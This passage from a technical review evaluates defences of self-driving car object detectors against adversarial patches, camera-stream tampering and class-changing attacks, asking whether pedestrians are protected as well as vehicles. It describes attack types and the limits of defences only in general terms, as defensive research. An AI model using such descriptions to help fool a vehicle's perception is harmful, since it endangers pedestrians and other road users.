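Zhang and Wang, Choi and Tian, and Lébé and colleagues all report mAP without separate scores for pedestrians and cars. An average can rise while one of the classes gets worse. Take an invented detector with two classes, tested under the same attack before and after adversarial training:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian AP under attack | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
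| Car AP under attack | 0.40 | 0.64 | +0.24 |
| Mean AP under attack | 0.35 | 0.43 | +0.08 |

A paper could truthfully report that the training improved robustness by 8 points, even though it made the detector 8 points worse at finding pedestrians under attack.

The average does limit how much each class could have lost. The KITTI tests cover three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian), so when the weaker attack reduced LipSSD's mAP from 76.8 to 75.9, the three classes lost a net total of 2.7 points. Unless the attack improved another class's score, pedestrians lost at most 2.7 points. This is the closest these studies come to a result for pedestrians, and it is a good one. At a budget of 3, however, the mean fell by 11.9 points, so pedestrians could have lost anywhere from 0 to 36 points.

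Choi and Tian's average gain of 21 points is compatible with even larger differences between classes. All three classes could have gained equally, or cars and cyclists could have gained 31 or 32 points each and pedestrians none.

### Giving pedestrians more weight in training

Training could produce such a gap because a loss that adds up errors over all objects gives more weight to common classes, whereas mAP weights every class equally. Suppose 90% of the objects are cars and 10% are pedestrians, and a change to the network lowers the average loss for cars by 0.2 but raises it for pedestrians by 0.5. The average loss over all objects changes by 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.13, so minimizing it favors the change.

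Class-weighted training averages the loss within each class before combining the classes. With equal weights, the same change would raise the total by 0.15, and training would reject it. Worst-class training goes further and minimises the loss of whichever class is doing worst:

min_θ max_c L_c(θ)

where L_c is the average loss for class c under attack. This protects the weakest class but can sacrifice a lot of accuracy on the others for a small gain. It may also concentrate on pedestrians that no detector could find, such as those only a few pixels high. Both methods rely more heavily on the rarer class, so the network may memorise the few pedestrians it sees instead of learning to recognise new ones.

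Research on image classifiers has found that adversarial training can widen the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes, even when every class has the same number of training images. Differences in the number of images therefore can't fully explain the gap, and weighting the classes equally may not close it, though unequal weights could help. It is unclear how far this applies to detectors, where hard examples also differ in size and occlusion.

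Class-Wise Adversarial Training is meant to balance the classes in a detector. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares its mAP with those of Zhang and Wang's method and RobustDet, a detector that estimates whether an image is clean or adversarial and adjusts its weights accordingly. RobustDet had the highest mAP on both clean and adversarial images, but its mAP still fell by at least 20 points under attack. The comparison doesn't show whether the class-wise method helped the weakest class, which would be the main reason to use it.

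### Guarantees against patches

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one. Certified defences avoid this because they come with a proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed on a particular object. *DetectorGuard*, by Xiang and Mittal, introduced the first such defence against patches that hide objects from a detector.

DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates where objects are, regardless of their class. If the second network finds a cluster of evidence for an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert. If the detector draws a box where the second network finds nothing, the system keeps the box. The second network can therefore miss many objects without reducing the system's accuracy on clean images.

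The guarantee depends on the second network's narrow field of view. The network produces a grid of values, each based on a 33 × 33 pixel square, with neighbouring squares 8 pixels apart. A square patch 32 pixels wide can influence at most (32 + 33 − 1)/8 = 8 grid points in each direction, or 64 in total. To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal set the evidence at the affected points to zero for every allowed patch position, which is the worst an attacker can do. If the remaining evidence forms a cluster every time, no patch of that size can hide the object without setting off an alert.

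The proof covers only a single patch of limited size, not faint changes to the whole image, so it offers no guarantee against an attacker who can rewrite the camera stream, as the attacker in RoboTack can.

DetectorGuard counts as successful if it either detects part of the object or raises an alert. Xiang and Mittal argue that a patch may leave only a small part of an object recognisable, and that detecting part of a pedestrian is enough for a car to react. This is reasonable for a single image, but a tracker may fail to match a partial box to the pedestrian's existing track. For example, a box that covers only a quarter of a pedestrian has an IoU of 0.25 with the full box, which is too low for a tracker that requires 0.3.

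Alerts are harder to use. Xiang and Mittal suggest that the car could hand control back to the driver, but a driverless car has nobody to take over, and a driver who isn't watching the road may react too late, as in Tempe. Clean images can also trigger false alerts, as 4.1% did in one set of tests with YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC. A later version brought this rate below 1%, but at 30 frames a second even 1% would mean a false alert about every three seconds. The car would have to ignore brief alerts, so the guarantee for a single image would no longer ensure that the car reacts.

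### Why certification favours large objects

In the same tests, DetectorGuard certified 26.6% of objects against a patch that didn't touch them, 19.9% against one that partly overlapped them, and 7.1% against one placed on them. AP on clean images fell only from 92.6% to 91.3%. On COCO, DetectorGuard certified just 2.4% of objects against a patch placed on them.

Object size explains much of this. Objects smaller than the patch made up 15% of those in PASCAL VOC, 45% in COCO, and about the same share in KITTI. Xiang and Mittal found that most of the objects they couldn't certify were small.

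The DetectorGuard paper also reports tests on KITTI, but pools the results for all classes. It breaks down results by class only for PASCAL VOC, so the KITTI results don't show whether the guarantee covers pedestrians less often than cars.

The geometry suggests that a patch can remove a larger share of the evidence for a pedestrian than for a car. If a pedestrian's box is 40 × 100 pixels and a car's is 120 × 100, about 153 grid points have receptive fields that overlap the pedestrian, and about 323 have receptive fields that overlap the car. A patch placed on the object can remove up to 64 of these points, which is 42% of the evidence for the pedestrian and 20% for the car.

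*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) outputs a bounding box instead of an alert. The system draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side of the image and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then repeats this with the other side blanked out. If a line misses the patch, one of the two resulting images doesn't contain the patch. The system adds any objects it finds this way to those from the full image and merges duplicates. It doesn't require information about the patch's size, shape or position.

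ObjectSeeker certified about two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard and lowered clean performance by about 1%. But with 11 lines in each direction, it has to run the detector 45 times per frame, 44 times on masked images and once on the full image. A camera at 30 frames a second would require 1,350 runs a second, while DetectorGuard adds little computation to its detector.

Narrow objects may be at a disadvantage here too. In an image 1,200 pixels wide, 11 vertical lines are 100 pixels apart. With the focal length assumed earlier, the back of a car 10 metres away is 180 pixels wide, so at least one line always crosses it and can separate a patch from clean bodywork. An adult at that distance is 50 pixels wide, so a vertical line crosses them only half the time. Horizontal lines help both about equally because their heights are similar. More lines would reduce the difference but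 take more time.

*CertMask* (2025) describes a way to certify masking defences that requires less computation, but leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work. For perturbations spread over the whole image, certified detection is further from practical use. Lébé and colleagues point out that median smoothing, which guarantees both boxes and classes by combining many noisy copies of an image, used 2,000 runs of the detector for each result. At 5 milliseconds a run, that would take 10 seconds, in which a car at 45 km/h would travel 125 metres.

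### What to report for each class

A robustness report should give recall and AP for each class, on clean and perturbed images, at the confidence threshold the car uses. It should break these results down by distance and size in the image, and list children separately from adults. For certified defences, it should also state the share of each class that the guarantee covers, because a guarantee that covers 20% of all objects may cover hardly any distant pedestrians. It should give the patch size for that guarantee both in pixels and as a share of the object.

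The number of test objects in each class also matters. If a detector finds 60% of 200 pedestrians and 60% of 5,000 cars, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points for pedestrians and 1.4 for cars, even if every object is independent. The test could therefore miss a defence's 5-point improvement in pedestrian recall. The true margin is often wider, because repeated views of the same person in consecutive frames add less information than views of different people.

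Much of this would require little extra work, since calculating mAP already involves calculating the AP for each class. Shared tools could make it routine. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) describes software that tests most prominent detector designs against standard attacks and ordinary image corruptions, and stores the results. It supports PASCAL VOC, COCO and LVIS, but no driving dataset.

The US braking standard FMVSS 127, issued in 2024, sets different requirements for pedestrians and vehicles, and tests pedestrian braking in daylight and in the dark. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, also tests the two separately. Neither set of tests appears to include adversarial patterns or altered camera images, so a good result shows only how the car responds to ordinary targets.

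Testers could dress the pedestrian dummy in patterned clothing, but they would have to choose the pattern. If they published one pattern in advance, manufacturers could train their detectors to recognise it without making them more robust to others. A pattern designed on a public detector might also have little effect on a commercial car, as was the case for most published sign attacks. The car could then pass the test and still be vulnerable to an attacker who knew its detector.

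## Checking detections against time, motion and other sensors

Some defences leave the detector unchanged and compare its output with other evidence, such as earlier frames, the object's motion or a second sensor. In tests they catch many attacks, including some that hide a road user from the detector. But most need several frames to react, and at 45 km/h a car travels 0.83 metres between frames from a 15 Hz camera. The danger of this delay depends on how fast the car is approaching the object, so a single setting protects road users unequally.

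### Whether an object moves like its class

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, a monitor for attacks that change an object's class. PercepGuard uses the object's track, which consists of the centre, height and width of its box in each frame. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward, predicts the class from the track without using the image. If its prediction differs from the detector's class, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, an object labelled "person" that stays directly ahead of a car driving at 60 km/h should trigger the alarm.

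On recorded drives from BDD100K, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects. Man and colleagues then added digital patches that made the detector label cars as people. PercepGuard caught more than 99% of the mislabelled cars when the attacker did not try to evade it. Adaptive attackers, who knew how PercepGuard worked, also tried to change the shape of the bounding boxes, which reduced the share caught to 86% with the largest patch.

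To make evasion harder, they gave the network the car's own velocity and its velocity relative to the object. In the CARLA simulator, this version caught 99% of the adaptive attacks but had a false alarm rate of 8%. The paper's headline figures of 5% and 99% therefore come from different tests.

Even a 5% false alarm rate is high on a busy street. If a car tracks 20 objects and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Man and colleagues recommend passing the alarm to the planner as a warning, not as an instruction to ignore the object.

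The monitor needed only five frames to decide, which the paper converts to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But its videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered almost a second of motion. At 30 frames a second, a pedestrian walks only about 19 centimetres in five frames, so a real system might need much longer than 0.17 seconds to detect enough movement.

In road tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The optimised patterns in all these experiments made vehicles look like people, which could cause an unneeded stop. Man and colleagues report no attacks that made a pedestrian look like a vehicle, although the crash in Tempe shows how dangerous it can be to misclassify a person crossing the road.

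A class check also can't reveal a pedestrian the detector misses, because without a box PercepGuard has no track to classify and no label to compare it with. Man and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking the camera against another sensor, such as LiDAR.

### Comparing a frame with an altered copy

*Weighted Average Precision* (Chai, Lu and Velipasalar) runs the detector on each frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels. Reducing the colour levels should hardly change the detections in an ordinary frame, but it often disrupts an adversarial perturbation. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the copy but not in the original, the two outputs disagree, so the method can detect that an object has vanished, which PercepGuard can't do.

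On single frames from BDD100K, the comparison was right only about 72% of the time. When Chai and colleagues required a large disagreement in three consecutive frames before raising an alarm, accuracy rose to between 91% and 98%, depending on the attack. The main error rates they report are 2.86% false positives and 3.16% false negatives, which would give an accuracy of about 97% with equal numbers of clean and attacked sequences. Accuracy reached that level for three of the five attacks, so the error rates must have been higher for the other two.

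If every new frame from a 15 Hz camera had a 2.86% chance of triggering a false alarm, the car would get one about every 2.3 seconds. The three-frame rule also misses shorter attacks, such as the hijacking attack by Jia and colleagues, which sometimes needed only one or two frames.

Pedestrians may benefit less than cars. Reducing the number of colours mostly changes the detection of small objects, even in clean images, so Chai and colleagues gave small boxes less weight to avoid false alarms. A box of area m has a weight of m/(m + α), where α is a constant. If α were 4,000 pixels, a car's box of 12,000 pixels would have a weight of 0.75 and a pedestrian's box of 4,000 pixels would have a weight of 0.5. An adult 30 metres away, with a box of about 970 pixels, would have a weight of 0.2. Other parts of the score don't depend on size, which limits the effect, but the distant pedestrian still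 contributes least to an alarm. Chai and colleagues don't report results by class or for attackers who tried to evade the comparison.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, look for inconsistencies in the images themselves. Their network takes two successive frames from three overlapping cameras and classifies them as clean or as one of three kinds of attack. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. However, they trained it on the same three kinds of attack and didn't test it against attackers who knew about it. When they used a method trained only on clean images, two of the three attacks were hard to tell from clean driving.

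The perfect score also doesn't rule out false alarms. With no errors in 1,780 clean samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17%, which would mean one every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second.

### Searching again for an object that vanishes

When an object disappears from the detections, *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searches for it with other detectors, which it creates while the car is driving. A small network turns random numbers into slight changes to an ordinary detector's weights, and the same numbers determine how AdROD shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image. Each new detector works on its own shuffled version, so a pattern that fools one is less likely to fool the rest.

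One mode runs ten of these detectors on every frame. This takes 13 times as long as running the ordinary detector and reaches only 5.4 frames a second on a small on-board computer. At 45 km/h, a car travels 2.3 metres between results.

The other mode saves time by running the new detectors only after a tracked object vanishes abruptly. Objects usually leave the picture gradually, as they recede or pass behind something. If a box disappears without shrinking first, a Kalman filter keeps predicting its position for a set number of frames. If the ordinary detector doesn't find the object again, AdROD runs the new detectors one at a time. It accepts only detections that match the predicted position and stops once it has recovered every missing object.

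Wu and colleagues tested this by driving towards a stop sign with a printed patch. Without a defence, the patch hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. With AdROD, the patch's average success rate over the approach was 3.3% when the system waited one frame before activating its extra detectors, 5.8% when it waited three and 7.9% when it waited five. Wu and colleagues chose three frames because a one-frame wait activated the extra detectors at almost every momentary miss.

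When no detections are missing, the on-demand mode adds about 3% to the detector's running time. During an attack, it takes about five times as long as the ordinary detector and processes 13.9 frames a second, slightly too slow to keep up with a 15 Hz camera.

The low success rates don't hold for every camera. In a separate test with a wide-angle camera on a car driving at 20 km/h, two versions of the patch fooled the undefended detector in 72% and 76% of frames. The on-demand mode reduced both rates only to about 34%.

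This mode also works only if the detector has found the object at least once. In simulated drives, it prevented all missed stops at up to 35 km/h, but at 40 km/h the car occasionally ran the stop sign because there were too few frames to establish a track. A pedestrian in patterned clothing who steps out from behind a van could pose the same problem at lower speeds, since the detector may never have found them.

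Wu and colleagues suggest running the full set of detectors periodically as a fallback. Doing this once a second would add about 85% to the computing load at 15 frames a second, and the car could still travel 12.5 metres before the next check.

Ordinary occlusion might also cause more false activations for pedestrians than for cars, because pedestrians disappear more abruptly. At 15 Hz, an adult 0.5 metres wide, walking at 1.4 metres a second, disappears behind the edge of a van in about five frames, while a car 4.5 metres long crossing at 20 km/h takes about 12. Nobody has measured how often such disappearances would activate AdROD.

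### AdROD's results for people and cars

The published results for people and cars come from AdROD's always-on mode, with patches added digitally to single images. An attack counted as successful if the detector found nothing, gave the wrong class or placed the box badly. The table compares AdROD with a detector that Wu and colleagues had trained against patches on stop signs.

| Target and patch | Ordinary detector | Trained on stop-sign attacks | AdROD, always on |
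|---|---|---|---|
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| Car, fixed patch position | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |
| Car, free patch position | 86.8% | 50.4% | 28.8% |

Attacks succeeded more often on cars than on people, with or without AdROD. AdROD reduced the success rate by 75% to 85% for people and by 67% to 73% for cars. The table doesn't establish which class is easier to protect, because the patches and the sources of the images differed. The images of people came from COCO, the dataset the detectors were trained on, while Wu and colleagues recorded the cars themselves.

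Training against attacks on stop signs worked well for stop signs, where no attack succeeded more than 19% of the time, and helped somewhat with cars. It did almost nothing for people, and the square patch even became more effective. In the outdoor stop-sign test, a detector trained against attacks on people did much worse than AdROD, while one trained against attacks on stop signs did about as well as AdROD. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that adversarial training on one class will protect another.

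In the same tests, JPEG compression reduced the success rate of the rectangular patch on people only from 68.5% to 67.4%. Other mild alterations may also have little effect on a visible patch. If so, the patch would fool the detector on both a frame and its altered copy, and Chai and colleagues' method, which looks for disagreement between the two, would miss it.

AdROD was fairly robust against attackers who knew everything about it except the random numbers. On stop signs, their best patch succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed without that knowledge.

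### When a second sensor rescues a missed pedestrian

LiDAR can compensate for a perturbed camera image if it detects the pedestrian and the fusion software accepts an object that only one sensor reports. Suppose an attack makes the camera miss every road user in 70% of frames, independently of LiDAR's misses. In this invented example, LiDAR misses pedestrians more often than vehicles because it has a shorter range for pedestrians.

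| Road user | Missed by LiDAR | Missed if one sensor is enough | Missed if both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pedestrian | 10% | 7% | 73% |
| Distant pedestrian | 80% | 56% | 94% |
| Distant car | 20% | 14% | 76% |

If a detection from either sensor is accepted, LiDAR recovers most of the nearby pedestrians and distant cars that the camera misses, but few of the distant pedestrians. Requiring both sensors to agree misses more objects than using the camera alone, but it removes false objects. If each sensor independently reports a false object in 1% of frames, accepting either sensor's detections gives false objects in about 2% of frames, compared with at most 0.01% if both must report the same object.

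Real systems often fall between these extremes and give the second sensor time to confirm a detection. Jha and colleagues found that Apollo's sensor fusion took longer to accept pedestrians whom only the camera had recognised. A driving system could limit the danger of this delay by slowing gently when one sensor detects something and braking hard once a second sensor confirms it.

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built a monitor for Apollo 7 that compares the camera, LiDAR, radar and fused outputs in pairs. One test checks whether both outputs in a pair contain the same number of objects in the area they both cover. A mismatch shows that one output has missed an object or reported one that isn't there, but a single test doesn't show which output is wrong. A third sensor can show this if only one of the three is wrong. This is less likely to work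 for pedestrians, because they reflect radar more weakly than cars do.

Another test compares positions and raises an alarm if they differ by at least 2.5 metres. This tolerance affects the two classes differently. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, an attack could shift a pedestrian's apparent position by 2.4 metres, from the middle of the lane to entirely outside it, without triggering the alarm. A car 1.8 metres wide, shifted by the same distance, would still overlap the lane by about 25 centimetres. Scaling the tolerance to the object's width would treat the two more alike, although ordinary measurement errors limit how small it can be.

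A driving system with an intact second sensor won't necessarily rely on it. Sahu and colleagues attacked only the cameras of two end-to-end driving systems that also use other sensors. They scored each drive by multiplying the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every camera frame reduced one system's score from 100 to 0.13 and the other's from 74 to 1.5. The scores come from a single route and vary a good deal, since the second system scored higher under some attacks than under none. Even so, the untouched sensors clearly didn't compensate for the blurred images.

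An attacker may also fool the camera and LiDAR at once. In principle, fusion can recover an object that one sensor still detects, but no rule for merging the results can recover an object that both miss. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* tested traffic cones, benches and toy cars with altered shapes, which change both the camera image and the laser returns. Both detectors missed the altered objects in 91% to 100% of the driving scenes. In a road test of LiDAR alone, the detector missed an altered cube in 107 of 108 frames.

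None of the objects was a person or a full-sized car. A particular shape would probably be harder to maintain in clothing, which moves with the wearer, but the result shows that using two sensors does not guarantee protection for either pedestrians or vehicles.

### Authenticating the camera link

PercepGuard and AdROD assume that the attacker can't alter the images inside the car. Man and colleagues leave that threat to intrusion detection, because someone with such access could also change the detections or driving decisions directly. RoboTack's attacker has access to the camera stream, and authenticating the camera link is a more direct defence against that attack.

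The camera and the driving computer share a secret key. For each frame, the camera calculates a short code from the key, the pixel values and a frame number, and sends the code along with the image. The computer repeats the calculation. If someone changes even one pixel on the way, the codes won't match. The frame number lets the computer detect old frames that an attacker resends. Without the key, the chance of guessing a 128-bit code is 1 in 2¹²⁸.

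This check doesn't depend on what the image shows, so it protects pedestrians and vehicles equally, and it can reject the first altered frame without waiting for a pattern of errors. But it has to process a lot of data. An uncompressed 1,920 × 1,080 colour camera produces about 93 megabytes a second at 15 frames a second.

Authentication can detect only changes made between the two calculations, so it misses any made inside the camera before the first or inside the computer after the second. Whether it would stop RoboTack depends on where the attacker alters the stream. It offers no protection against a patterned shirt or light shone into the lens, because both are part of the image the camera records.

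An attacker who can corrupt every frame could still make the camera useless, since the computer would reject every frame. The car could at least slow down and rely on its other sensors, though this would work less well for distant pedestrians.

### How long to wait for each class

AdROD uses the same waiting time for every object. No published test seems to compare separate waiting times for pedestrians and vehicles, but RoboTack's figures suggest what those times might be.

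The table shows three consequences of waiting. The success rates are for AdROD's stop sign. The last two columns give the share of natural gaps in detection that are long enough to activate a defence unnecessarily, based on the exponential distributions that Jha and colleagues fitted to runs of missed detections in normal driving.

| Wait | Distance at 45 km/h and 15 Hz | Attack success, stop sign | Pedestrian gaps that trigger it | Vehicle gaps that trigger it |
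|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 0.8 m | 3.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 frames | 2.5 m | 5.8% | 24% | 52% |
| 5 frames | 4.2 m | 7.9% | 6% | 27% |

In these data, waiting three frames for pedestrians would produce about as many false activations per gap as waiting five or six frames for vehicles. However, the fit understates how often long gaps occur, and the total number of false activations also depends on how many gaps each class has. A manufacturer would therefore have to measure these rates with its own detector.

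The wait also takes up a larger share of the attack when the target is a pedestrian. In RoboTack, the median attack that makes an object vanish lasts 14 frames for a pedestrian and 48 for a vehicle, so a three-frame wait takes up 21% of the attack on the pedestrian and 6% of the attack on the vehicle. A ten-frame wait would leave 4 frames for the pedestrian and 38 for the vehicle.

Much of this difference comes from how fast the car approaches the object. A car at 45 km/h that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 13 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is standing 16 metres ahead, that leaves 3 metres, so the car can delay braking by less than four frames. If the object is instead a car driving at a steady 25 km/h, the gap closes by only 0.37 metres per frame. Braking to match its speed takes up 2.6 metres of the gap, so the car behind can wait about 36 frames before it brakes.

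A stationary car 16 metres ahead would leave as little time as the pedestrian. Giving every pedestrian a short wait and every vehicle a long one would therefore fail in a traffic jam. A better rule would calculate the remaining time from distance and closing speed, then allow an extra margin for pedestrians because they can change direction quickly. Attackers would also find this rule harder to exploit by changing an object's class, since a pedestrian mislabelled as a vehicle would lose only the extra margin.

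### Keeping a vanished pedestrian in the world model

When AdROD fails to recover an object for some time, it issues a warning and switches off the extra detectors. The warning may mean that the attack has succeeded or that there was never an object. The planner then has to decide how long to act as if the pedestrian were still there.

Let p be the probability that the pedestrian is still in the car's path, H the harm of a collision and B the harm of braking unnecessarily. Braking is the better choice if

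pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + H)

If a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as an unneeded stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is there is above about 0.1%. This favours tracking a pedestrian for longer after the detector loses them. But unneeded stops also do harm, because hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, and the harm adds up when false alarms are frequent. One of the two driving systems that Sahu and colleagues tested has a safety controller that makes it more cautious. That system generally withstood the attacks better than the other, but without an attack it ran out of time after 74% of the route, partly because it kept stopping unnecessarily.

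A longer memory helps only if the predicted position remains useful. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second may have moved 2.8 metres after two seconds, or may have stopped. A tracker based on constant velocity could place a pedestrian on the far pavement while they are still standing in the lane. The planner would do better to keep a region that grows with time and covers everywhere the person could plausibly have reached. This region can fill the whole lane after two seconds, so it quickly restricts where the car can drive.

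A vehicle's lane limits where it can go, but the track the system keeps after losing sight of it can also be dangerously wrong. If the detector loses a car driving ahead at 25 km/h and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops within 5 metres. After two seconds, a constant-velocity track would place it 14 metres ahead of where it was lost, 9 metres beyond its real position. For vehicles, the system should therefore allow for hard braking as well as steady driving.

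The car can slow gently while it checks whether the pedestrian is still there, rather than ignoring the pedestrian or making an emergency stop. Suppose it is travelling at 45 km/h and the check takes one second. If it keeps its speed during the check and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops after 25.5 metres. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during the check before braking at the same rate, it stops after 20.7 metres. The 4.8 metres saved is the distance the car would travel in almost six frames at its original speed. If the alarm proves false, the car has lost only about 7 km/h.

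LiDAR could help the software decide when to drop the pedestrian. A missing camera detection is weak evidence that the road is clear, especially after a suspected attack. A laser pulse that reaches the road surface behind the predicted position is much stronger evidence, because a person standing there would have blocked it. The software could keep the pedestrian until enough pulses have passed through the region where they might be. It could also treat any solid return in the lane as an obstacle without recognising its class. This might reveal some of the altered objects that escaped both detectors, since they still reflected laser pulses. At long range, few pulses would cross a region as narrow as a pedestrian, so the car would have to slow down before it could rule out a person there.
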